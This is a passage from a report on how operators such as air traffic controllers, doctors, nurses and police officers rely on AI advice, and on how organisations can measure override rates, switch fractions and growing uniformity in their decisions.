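- Optimised advice came from a program that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The researchers also varied the explanation. At the lowest level, a line showed the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added a text that stated how far apart the advice aimed to keep the aircraft. Every controller received all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, and rated how far they agreed with each proposal:

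| | First conflict | Second conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Optimised advice rated above personal and group-average | No overall difference |
| Sweden | Personal and optimised advice rated above group-average | Personal and group-average advice rated above optimised |

Personal advice did well in Sweden but came second to optimised advice in one of the Italian conflicts. One likely reason is that the optimised advice aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when this distance was close to the one they had kept when working by hand. The personal advice also did not closely match how many controllers worked, because it was based on only six solutions per conflict and most controllers had varied theirs.

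The level of explanation had no overall effect, and if anything, controllers responded slightly worse to advice with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that a controller who can see the intended distance can also see when it isn't the one she would choose. They conclude that an explanation should help controllers decide whether a proposal suits the situation, even if they accept fewer proposals as a result. A controller who rejects a proposal because she understands it has used her judgement, but anyone evaluating the system by acceptance rate alone would count her rejection as a failure.

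### Preserving diversity or entrenching habits

MUFASA and MAHALO measured controllers' acceptance, agreement, response time and similar reactions. They did not compare the spread of controllers' final solutions under personal and shared advice, so they don't show whether personal advice keeps those solutions as varied as they were before.

Even if the variety survived, it might be of little use. Suppose a controller chooses a poor solution in 10 of 100 conflicts. A system built without her data would make mistakes mostly in other conflicts, so it might contradict her in nine of those ten. A system trained on her past choices might repeat seven of her mistakes and contradict her in only three. She would differ from her colleagues as much as before, but be less likely to discover her mistakes. And if she accepts this system's advice without examining the conflict, she is relying on her past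 judgement instead of judging the current conflict.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Guleria and colleagues showed two controllers each other's solutions. The more consistent controller accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to his own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted his colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Advice personalised only to him would not have shown him those alternatives.

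The same survey reviewed 16 papers and concluded that personalised advice tends to raise acceptance. It also warned that such advice may limit efficiency to the controller's own level, and that air traffic control research has barely considered whether controllers might trust it too much. This gap is serious because a design that makes people more willing to accept advice could also make them more willing to accept bad advice. MUFASA can't show whether this happens, since all of its proposals were safe.

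Westin and colleagues propose using personalised advice mainly to introduce a new system. The system would start by imitating the controller and then, as trust grows, move gradually towards better solutions, acting as a trainer. This could improve performance, but if every controller's system moved towards the same optimum, their decisions would become uniform. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend a compromise from the start, in which the system looks for the best solution, adjusts it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explains any departure from them.

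More uniform solutions may even be desirable here. Controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so each must understand what the other is doing and why. Westin acknowledges that training in such workplaces deliberately harmonises working styles. Personalised advice is most useful where several solutions are equally safe and colleagues don't need to predict which one an operator will choose.

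### Combining answers given separately

Another way to protect independent judgement is to keep the advice from the person altogether. Berger and colleagues, whose datasets also showed how often people and AI systems share errors, tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
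3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and that answer decides.

Write *p* for the accuracy of each person and *q* for that of the AI. If all errors are independent,

accuracy = *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If doctors are right on 80% of scans and the program is right on 90%, as in the earlier example, the procedure is right on 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 92.8% of scans and needs the second doctor for 26% of them.

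Real errors overlap more than those in the example. If the second doctor sided with the program as often as the second person sided with the AI in Berger and colleagues' datasets, both when it was right and when it was wrong, the procedure would be right on 88.5% of scans. A single doctor who saw the program's advice, and changed her mind as often as people in the datasets did, would be right on 84.5%. The program alone would be more accurate than either.

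In the datasets themselves, the procedure was more accurate than advice-taking in all ten cases, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. Less accurate people gained 8 points, compared with 1.9 for the most accurate third. When the AI explained its advice, the procedure did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

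The gain depends on the AI being right most of the time. The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than advice-taking when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. A hospital that keeps people in the process mainly to catch the AI's mistakes has reason to hesitate before adopting the procedure, because people who saw wrong advice caught more of those mistakes than the procedure did.

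These figures come from recombining answers that people had already given in other experiments. Nobody in those experiments knew that a rule would combine their answer with others, and someone who expects a colleague to resolve any disagreement might take less care. The procedure also takes time, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A clinic that already pays two radiologists to read every mammogram could save work this way, but a control room with one dispatcher on duty could not use it.

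### Who decides when a rule counts the answers

Berger and colleagues argue that the procedure preserves human agency because a person always supports the final choice. The AI's answer can't become the final choice unless at least one person has reached it independently. But this protects the group's agency more than any individual's.

In the example with scans, a doctor who takes advice at the rates in the datasets keeps her own answer in about 70% of her disagreements with the program. Under the procedure, her answer prevails only if the second doctor agrees with it, which would be about 35% of the time. Her effective authority falls by half, and most of what she loses passes to a colleague she may never speak to. The program doesn't bypass her judgement by itself, but the procedure allows her to be outvoted however good her reasons are.

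Those reasons matter if she knows something the others don't. Suppose she recognises a harmless blood vessel that both the program and the second doctor mistake for a tumour. The rule counts her answer as one of three votes and records a tumour. The hospital could let her explain her view to the second doctor first, but then he would no longer judge independently. It could instead let her reopen a case after being outvoted. That would restore some of her formal authority, but it would also let her insist on her mistakes.

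It may also be unclear who is accountable for the result. An employer or a court may want to hold one person responsible, but the first doctor may have opposed the decision and the second may have seen only one scan in four. A hospital that adopts such a rule has in effect made part of the decision in advance, so it would be unfair to blame an error entirely on whoever signed the report.

The rule also does not help when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, because their answers agree and the case never reaches a second person. The figures in Berger and colleagues' study imply that this happened in about 10% of all cases.

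### Answering before the advice appears

An operator who works alone can still form an independent judgement if the system requires her to answer before it shows its advice. This is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, automatic thinking. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs with AI advice, including one in which people had to answer first. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away.

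An operator can read an AI's explanation without thinking about the case. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If the operator has to answer before seeing the AI's advice, she has to attempt the problem herself. Her first answer also provides a record for measuring how much the advice changed her judgement.

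The main objection to these designs is that people dislike the extra work. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A nurse who has to enter her own assessment before every alert may type whatever gets her to the next screen fastest, giving an answer that is independent of the system but has little judgement behind it.

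Later results are also less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such help most. Most of the favourable evidence comes from single decisions in experiments, so it is a poor guide to how a design works when an operator meets it hundreds of times a month.

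Answering first can also make people stubborn, which may be why the prostate readers described earlier changed so few of their scores. Whether this helps depends on how often the advice is better than the first answer. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend the opposite order for air traffic control, with advice given before the controller decides how to act. This order probably makes advice easier to accept, because the controller has no plan to give up, but it removes the independent judgement that the forcing designs try to create.

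Requiring operators to give their own answer before seeing the software's can work only if they have time to reach one. A radiologist can form a view before opening the software's marks, but the dispatcher who had two minutes to check a switching action could not have finished her own analysis first. An earlier warning would help her more than a requirement to answer first.

### Panels of AI advisers

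Several advisers might leave people more room to disagree than one does, because disagreement among the advisers shows that the answer is open to question. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind, answering each one before and after seeing the advice.

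In the main experiment, 260 people saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and a language model wrote the explanations for its advice. Without advice, people were right about 64% of the time.

Answering before seeing advice did not by itself protect correct answers. When a single adviser wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, people kept their answer 49% of the time on questions about income, 73% on reoffending and 56% on dating. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

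Three advisers led to better final answers than one in two of the tasks. For income, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and for dating the median rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. The number of advisers also made little difference to how often people changed their minds. What mattered was whether the advisers agreed. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when it contradicted their own:

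| Advisers' votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to none | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Two to one | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five to none | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous advice was especially harmful when wrong. In the income task, people whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. Some participants said a majority seemed more likely to be right, while others said they felt pressure to go along with it. Another 88 people received advice from three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but on average this did not make them rely on the advice more.

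### How much agreement should count

Following a unanimous panel is often sensible. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, analyse panels whose members make independent errors and are all equally accurate. If each adviser is right with probability *p* and the majority leads by *d* votes, then before taking any other evidence into account,

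probability that the majority is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*).

If independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 70% chance of being right when it leads by one vote, 93% when it leads by three and 99% when it leads by five. A three-to-two vote is therefore no better evidence than one adviser's opinion. With five such advisers, 44% of votes would be this close, which may help explain why the larger panel brought so little benefit.

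Under the formula, a four-to-one vote should be as convincing as a three-to-none vote, because both have a lead of three. Yet people switched less often after four to one in every task, by 10 to 21 percentage points. A visible dissenter seems to make it easier to keep one's own view even when the evidence is equally strong, which helps when the majority is wrong and does harm when it is right.

Large panels will often look divided even when they are reliable. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Showing operators only the majority's answer to avoid confusing them would hide the disagreement that encourages people to think again, and would make a narrow majority look the same as a unanimous one.

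The calculation assumes that the advisers' errors are independent, which is rarely true of real advisers. Three identical advisers would always agree, but their answer would be right only 70% of the time instead of 93%. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers all came from one model trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some errors. The correlated forecasts of three companies' language models suggest that commercial systems may share errors too. An operator who sees only the advisers' answers can't tell whether they were reached independently.

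A panel can also make the decisions of everyone who consults it more alike, because they all see the same unanimous errors. If two radiologists read the same mammogram, giving each a different adviser might keep their errors more independent than showing both the whole panel. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment could not test this, since it measured how each participant responded alone. Using different advisers would work only if the two tended to miss different cancers, which a hospital would have to check before buying them.

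## How to detect that operators no longer decide

The simplest measure of whether operators still decide is the override rate, the share of cases in which they reject or change the system's output. Any organisation that stores both the output and the final decision can calculate it. Operators who examine every case carefully can also have a low override rate, so a low rate alone does not prove that operators have stopped judging for themselves.

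### VioGén and the 95% figure

Most Spanish police forces use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each risk factor, such as death threats or the use of weapons, as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police provide. The officer can raise the level but can't lower it.

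*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers keep the risk level VioGén assigns in 95% of cases. It concludes that VioGén is in practice "an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight".

The audit takes the 95% figure from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a study from that year. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas list Zurita Bayona as a collaborator in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about the system's risk assessment, so the figure probably comes from someone who knew VioGén well. But it is more than a decade old and describes how officers responded to an earlier version of the score. The developers have since revised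 the form, and in March 2019 they added a separate calculation of homicide risk, after which the number of cases rated high nearly doubled.

In one passage, Eticas also gives the figure a different meaning, writing that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, rather than that the score was kept in 95% of cases. If 1,000 officers each handled 20 cases and raised the level in one of them, the level would be kept in 95% of cases, but every officer would have overridden the system once.

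Even a current and correctly quoted override rate would not show whether officers were judging well. Suppose VioGén assigns risk levels to 1,000 women, 50 of the levels are too low, and officers raise 50 levels, an override rate of 5%. If they raise the 50 that are too low, they correct every error. If they pick 50 at random, the override rate is the same, but on average they correct only two or three errors, leave 47 or 48 women with too little protection, and raise about as many levels that were already right.

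VioGén's rules make its override rate especially hard to interpret. An officer who thinks a risk level is too high cannot lower it, so the statistics count her as agreeing. Officers also influence the score beforehand by choosing which risk factors to mark as present. An officer who has learned which answers lead to a medium score could get one without overriding anything.

Changes in the override rate can be more informative than its level. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't make the scores more accurate, so if overrides fell because officers were busier, they were probably checking less.

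In February 2018, a woman in Castellón reported her husband to the police. As AlgorithmWatch recounts, she had recordings of him saying that they would all end up dead. An officer entered her answers into VioGén, the risk-assessment software, and issued a report that rated the risk as low. Seven months later, the man killed their two daughters. The officer may have considered the rating and agreed with it, or may have thought the danger was greater until the software rated it low. We can't tell which from the rating, because nobody recorded what the officer thought before seeing it.

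### One judgement before the advice and one after

Researchers obtain the operator's unaided judgement with the protocol used to calculate the weight of advice. The operator judges the case alone, sees the advice and then makes a final decision.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used this order. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices, and only two tested people who knew the field or used such systems, so the method is better established than any finding about trained operators.

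Suppose a triage nurse assigns each of 200 patients to one of five levels of urgency, first alone and then with a system's advice. Her first judgement matches the advice for 140 patients, and she sticks to it. It differs for the other 60:

| Before the nurse saw the advice | Cases | She switched to the advice | She kept her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the system was right | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Only the nurse was right | 15 | 9 | 6 |
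| Both were wrong, with different answers | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Researchers use four measures to describe such a record. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), among other papers, uses the first two.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all cases in which the final decision matches the advice | (140 + 43) / 200 = 91.5% |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the operator adopts the advice | 43 / 60 = 72% |
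| Relative AI reliance | Where only the system was right at first, share of cases in which the operator adopts its answer | 32 / 40 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | Where only the operator was right at first, share of cases in which she keeps her answer | 6 / 15 = 0.40 |

### What each number hides

The nurse would have agreed with the system 70% of the time even if she had never seen its advice, so an agreement fraction of 91.5% overstates how often she follows it.

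The switch fraction leaves out those cases, so it is the closest of the four to a measure of effective authority. The nurse kept her own judgement in 17 of 60 disagreements, or 28%. But the switch fraction doesn't show whether she was right to switch, because it counts the 32 switches that corrected a mistake together with the nine that introduced one and the two that replaced one wrong answer with another.

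Relative AI reliance counts only the corrections, so a nurse who copied every answer without looking would score a perfect 1, but her relative self-reliance would be 0. A nurse who ignored all advice would have the opposite scores. Neither measure means much alone, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that some researchers add them together while others report them as a pair.

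The sum shows whether an operator can tell good advice from bad. A nurse who switched at random in 72% of disagreements would on average score 0.72 and 0.28, which add up to 1. The nurse in the example scored 0.80 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20, because she switched in 80% of the cases where only the system was right and in 60% of those where only she was. But she alone was right in just 15 cases, so chance could easily have produced this 20-point gap. The 95% confidence interval for her relative self-reliance runs from about 0.20 to 0.64.

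Her refusals did not improve her accuracy. By switching when she did, she gained 32 right answers and lost nine, a net gain of 23 over working alone. If she had always followed the system, she would have gained 40 and lost 15, a net gain of 25. Her refusals avoided six errors but rejected eight corrections. This could still be a good exchange if the six patients were in danger and the eight would only have waited longer than necessary, but all four measures count every error equally.

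The measures also miss cases in which the nurse made the same mistake as the system before she saw its advice. These cases are among the 140 initial agreements and look the same as those in which both were right.

The protocol works less well when an operator consults a language model in a conversation. Each answer may shape her next question, so there is no single piece of advice to accept or reject. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests tracking how people's reliance changes from turn to turn and comparing their drafts with the final text. If the operator must eventually choose one action, a judgement recorded before the conversation would still show whether the conversation changed her choice.

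### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The more accurate a system is, the longer it takes to find out how operators respond to its mistakes. Among the nurse's 200 patients, there were only 15 cases in which she was right and the system was wrong. Planting errors, like the wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, provides such cases quickly.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a setting much closer to real work. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses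 an AI system supposedly recommended, and the physician could change the prescription. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers had made up all the recommendations. Each physician received four that were safe and two that called for an extreme underdose or overdose. The first was always safe, to establish some trust.

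The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts cases where the physician let the recommendation stand but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That colleague would probably have caught the error. But physicians had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request did not always mean that they had noticed a problem with the advice.

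Even 83% may be too high. Extreme doses are easier to spot than moderate ones, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. The physicians were also under no time pressure.

Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily a mistake, since the physician may have preferred another reasonable dose. But it shows again that an override rate is weak evidence of independent judgement. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would stop about eight of them at the rates in the experiment, along with about 287 safe ones. The override rate of about 30% would suggest great independence, although fewer than 3% of the overrides would concern unsafe advice.

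Physicians may also have refused a recommendation and still let it influence their dose. Festor and colleagues measured the weight of advice, which is how far a physician moves towards a recommendation as a fraction of the gap, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. The same weight changes a dose more when the advice is extreme. If a physician intends to give 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and moves a fifth of the way towards it, she prescribes 0.28, even if she would never let a machine give 0.60. In the experiment, the average noradrenaline dose shifted by 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. A log that recorded only a physician's refusal would not show that the advice had changed her dose.

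The researchers also tested pressure from a colleague. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, first decided to stop the unsafe recommendation but then agreed to let it through.

### Good and misleading predictions for nurses

In a 2025 study at Ohio State University, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods varied AI advice from very good to very bad. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results on a screen, and rate their concern for the patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations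 that pointed out relevant data, and with both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages measure changes in how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Suppose that without AI, their average concern was 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a decline of 100% would close it. After a decline of 120%, participants would worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

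Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference, even when the annotated data contradicted the prediction. Some of the worst predictions concerned patients whom participants judged easily without AI, so the advice led them to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right.

Averaging the results could hide this harm. If nine predictions in ten improved performance by 60% and the tenth reduced it by 108%, the average would still be a gain of about 43%. The researchers therefore recommend testing people with strong, mediocre and poor advice and reporting each result separately. They call this Joint Activity Testing.

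The article in AI Frontiers often calls the participants "nurses", but 97% of them were students. Although the researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how well experienced staff would cope.

The physicians in London resisted bad advice much better, and several differences between the studies could explain why. They were practising in the field, they had chosen a dose before they saw the advice, and an extreme dose is easier to recognise as wrong than a percentage is. A hospital can't tell from either study how its staff would respond to its own system, so it has to test them with the kinds of error that system makes.

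The test also needs enough errors to give a precise estimate. If a nurse catches eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If ten nurses together catch 80 of 100, the interval for the group is about 71% to 87%, provided they are roughly equally good at catching errors. A short test therefore estimates a ward's catch rate more precisely than any one nurse's.

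### Evidence from live logs

Logs from daily work cover conditions that simulations leave out, such as night shifts, interruptions and hundreds of alerts a month. The most useful entries record how long operators took to decide, what they looked at and why they overrode the system.

The time between the advice and the approval limits how thoroughly an operator can have checked the advice. If a dispatcher needs five minutes to check a switching action in a simulator, an approval after 20 seconds shows that she did not run that check. She may have studied the overloaded line beforehand, though, and a ten-minute delay may only mean that she was interrupted. Comparing one dispatcher's times across many cases reveals more. If she approves complicated actions as quickly as simple ones, her approvals probably depend little on the details of the case.

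Software can also record whether an operator opened the data behind the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats heavy reliance with little checking of sources as a possible warning sign, even when other measures look good. An operator who never opens the data may have avoided errors so far only by luck.

But the Imperial simulation shows how such a record can mislead. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report that the 19 physicians whose gaze was successfully tracked with glasses looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe. There was no clear increase in their attention to its explanations, and they did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more. Yet the physicians in the study stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, probably because they had already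 examined the patient. A hospital that counted only what staff opened after the advice appeared might have judged them careless.

Asking operators what they used is not a reliable substitute for tracking their gaze. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. With 19 participants, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Tracking gaze on a real ward would require less intrusive equipment, and Nagendran and colleagues point out that the cameras would also film staff and patients.

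The reasons given for overrides can show whether operators contribute something the system lacks. A police dispatcher who writes that a bridge is open adds a fact her colleagues can check. One who selects "professional judgement" from a menu may have an equally good reason, but nobody can learn from it. Requiring reasons only for overrides makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking for a reason in a random sample of approvals would reduce this imbalance and show whether operators can say what convinced them.

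Logs can also show whether a cut-off in the score determines the outcome. In version 4.0 of VioGén's form, the cut-off between low and medium risk was a total of 21.886. Two women with totals of 21.8 and 21.9 are in practically the same danger, but under the rules Eticas describes, the police reassess low-risk cases every 60 days and medium-risk cases every 30. Officers who judge each case for themselves should raise the risk level much more often at a total of 21.8 than at 12. If they hardly ever raise it at either total, the cut-off probably determines the outcome of most cases near it.

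Only someone with the records can make this comparison. Eticas asked for VioGén's original data but did not get it, so it had to rely on interviews, published research and public homicide records.

### A framework for oversight, applied to air traffic control

A log is of little use if nobody has the job of examining it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for assigning this work. In each part of the framework, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act and then intervene. They do so in three layers, which the air traffic control example describes as follows:

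- In the real-time layer, controllers and their supervisors watch the software's predictions and recommendations. They can accept, change or reject a recommendation, ask someone else to verify it, or switch off part of the software.
- In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, engineers and developers look for patterns, for instance in a weekly or monthly review. They study which recommendations controllers accepted and rejected, and they can replay incidents.
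- In the compliance layer, auditors and compliance officers check that the organisation follows its rules. They can demand evidence, order corrections and suspend a system.

Air traffic control is well suited to detecting when operators no longer decide because its systems log every action controllers take, including their conversations with pilots and supervisors. These records need a separate review because a controller may have a good reason for each approval and not notice that she hasn't rejected a recommendation in three months.

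In the example, developers examine rejected recommendations mainly to find faults in the software, so their review is less likely to reveal that controllers have been bypassed. Gaube and colleagues also count every decision to accept or override a suggestion as oversight. By that definition, the artillery targeter who clicked "accept" on one potential target after another was overseeing the system, whether or not he could have recognised a bad target.

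To detect bypass, the people in the systemic layer would also need to know what controllers would have done without the recommendation. A few weeks after a conflict, they could use the replay tools to show a controller the same traffic with the recommendation hidden and have the controller resolve it again. Disguising the traffic would help, since the controllers in MUFASA did not recognise their own earlier solutions. But controllers don't always solve the same conflict in the same way, so one mismatch would be weak evidence of bypass. Reviewers would need several replays without the recommendation to learn how much a controller's solutions vary anyway.

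The framework includes a template for organisations to fill in, which its developers applied to hiring, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis as well as air traffic control. In the hiring example, filling it in showed that two people with overlapping duties might each leave a problem to the other. These exercises suggest that the template helps people notice gaps in a plan, but the developers did not test whether operators then catch more errors or keep more influence over decisions.

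### Does testing change what it measures?

People who know they are taking part in an experiment may be more alert than usual. In the Imperial simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the physicians knew that nobody had yet evaluated the AI in live use. On an ordinary shift, where errors are rare and the product is familiar, they might catch a smaller share of them. But a real patient could make them more careful, so the simulation's result isn't necessarily an upper limit on the share they would catch.

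An organisation can reduce this problem by spreading a few planted errors over months of training on past cases, so that staff know tests take place but not when. Planting errors in live work is riskier, because the software would have to reveal each false recommendation before anyone acted on it, and staff who had seen several might start to reject good advice.

Telling people their results also changes how they behave. Gaole He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice, and some of them took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Those who had overestimated their ability tended to rely on the AI more appropriately afterwards. Those who had underestimated it relied on the AI less appropriately, perhaps because they now thought themselves better than the system. A hospital that gives nurses their results should therefore test them again to see how the feedback affected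 them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can be calculated only when someone knows which answer was right, and in much professional work nobody knows. Doctors disagree on the best dose of fluid for a patient with sepsis, and the physicians in London prescribed widely varying doses before they saw any advice. VioGén's scores are hard to check for a different reason. If a woman with a high score receives protection and her former partner leaves her alone, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked.

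Researchers can often identify clearly bad advice even when they can't identify the best. For the Imperial simulation, a panel of intensive care specialists confirmed that the unsafe doses were inappropriate. Festor and colleagues also suggest using legal standards to decide which doses are unsafe. They acknowledge that a system meant to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend a treatment most specialists consider wrong. A test based on specialists' agreement would then count refusing the better treatment as a success.

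The switch fraction can be calculated without knowing which decision is right, because it compares the operator's first judgement with her final decision. It can therefore show that operators nearly always switch to the system's advice, even where experts disagree about what is best. A hospital could find that its physicians have little influence over sepsis doses without knowing whether giving them more would benefit patients.

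### Measuring influence without asking first

Asking operators to answer before they see the AI's advice, as some forcing designs do, also changes their work, because it takes time and may make them less willing to change their answers. An operator who adopts the AI's answer in 72% of disagreements during a study might do so more often when nobody asks for her own answer first.

One way to check whether operators still decide is to ask for their own judgement first, but only in a random sample of cases. The Spanish police, for example, could have officers enter their own risk level in one case in 20 before the software displays its level. If officers raised the software's level much more often in these cases than in the rest, asking for their judgement first would be affecting their decisions. It would also suggest that they usually accept many levels they would have questioned if they had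 thought about the case first.

Another solution is to hide the advice in randomly chosen cases and compare operators' decisions with what the system would have recommended. Write *A* for the share of cases in which decisions match the advice when operators can see it, and *B* for the share when they can't. If operators never abandon an answer that the system shares, then

switch fraction = (*A* − *B*) / (1 − *B*).

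For the nurse, *A* is 91.5% and *B* is 70%, so the result is 0.215 / 0.30, or 72%. This is the same switch fraction as before, but she doesn't have to answer any case twice.

This method needs a larger number of cases. With 200 in each group, the difference of 21.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Reducing that to about two points would take more than 2,000 cases in each group, which a large hospital could collect but a small control room could not. The method also doesn't show which individual decisions the advice changed.

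Hiding an AI's advice from operators is hard to justify if the advice prevents serious harm. A hospital with a reliable sepsis alert should not switch it off for some patients to learn how much its nurses depend on it. It could more safely switch the alert off for some patients during a trial period, before anyone knows whether the alert helps, or test the nurses on records of past patients, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

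## How to detect growing uniformity among operators

Records of individual performance can't show that operators' decisions are becoming more alike, as happened with the two doctors whose estimates of bowel cancer risk moved closer together. To detect this, a hospital has to compare its staff's decisions on the same cases, with and without the AI's advice.

Individual results can improve while shared failures stay as common as before. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, followed commercial AI systems over three years, with three systems tested on each of 11 datasets. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its gains came from cases that both of the others had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected. On one dataset, Amazon's text-analysis system corrected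 78 cases that all three systems had failed, but began to fail on 78 others that its two competitors already got wrong. Amazon's accuracy rose, but that figure could not show that the three systems still shared as many failures as before.

Ordinary work rarely produces the necessary data, because usually only one operator judges each case. Double reading and second opinions are exceptions, but a second reader who has seen the first reader's verdict isn't judging independently. Most organisations therefore have to arrange for several people to judge the same cases.

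### A noise audit, step by step

In what Kahneman and Sibony call a noise audit, organisers give many people the same problem and measure how much their answers differ. In McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical data on one company and found that any two valuations differed by 44% on average. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 senior executives gave a median guess of 10% for the variation in expert judgements, when it can be four to five times that.

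Audits of this kind normally look for too much variation. With a few changes, the same procedure can show whether advice has reduced it:

1. Choose past cases that cover the usual range of work, with all the material operators would have had. Add some on which the system gave wrong advice.
2. Decide whether operators will answer with a number, a category or an action, as they would at work.
3. Describe the exercise neutrally. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* recommends calling it a "decision making study" and promising staff that nobody will share their individual answers.
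4. Have everyone work at the same time, without conferring.
5. For each case, show the advice to a randomly chosen half of the operators, and draw new halves for the next case.
6. Repeat a few cases in disguise, to find out how often operators disagree with themselves.
7. Compare the operators who saw the advice with one another, then do the same for those who did not.
8. Report the results for the group to the staff and the managers.

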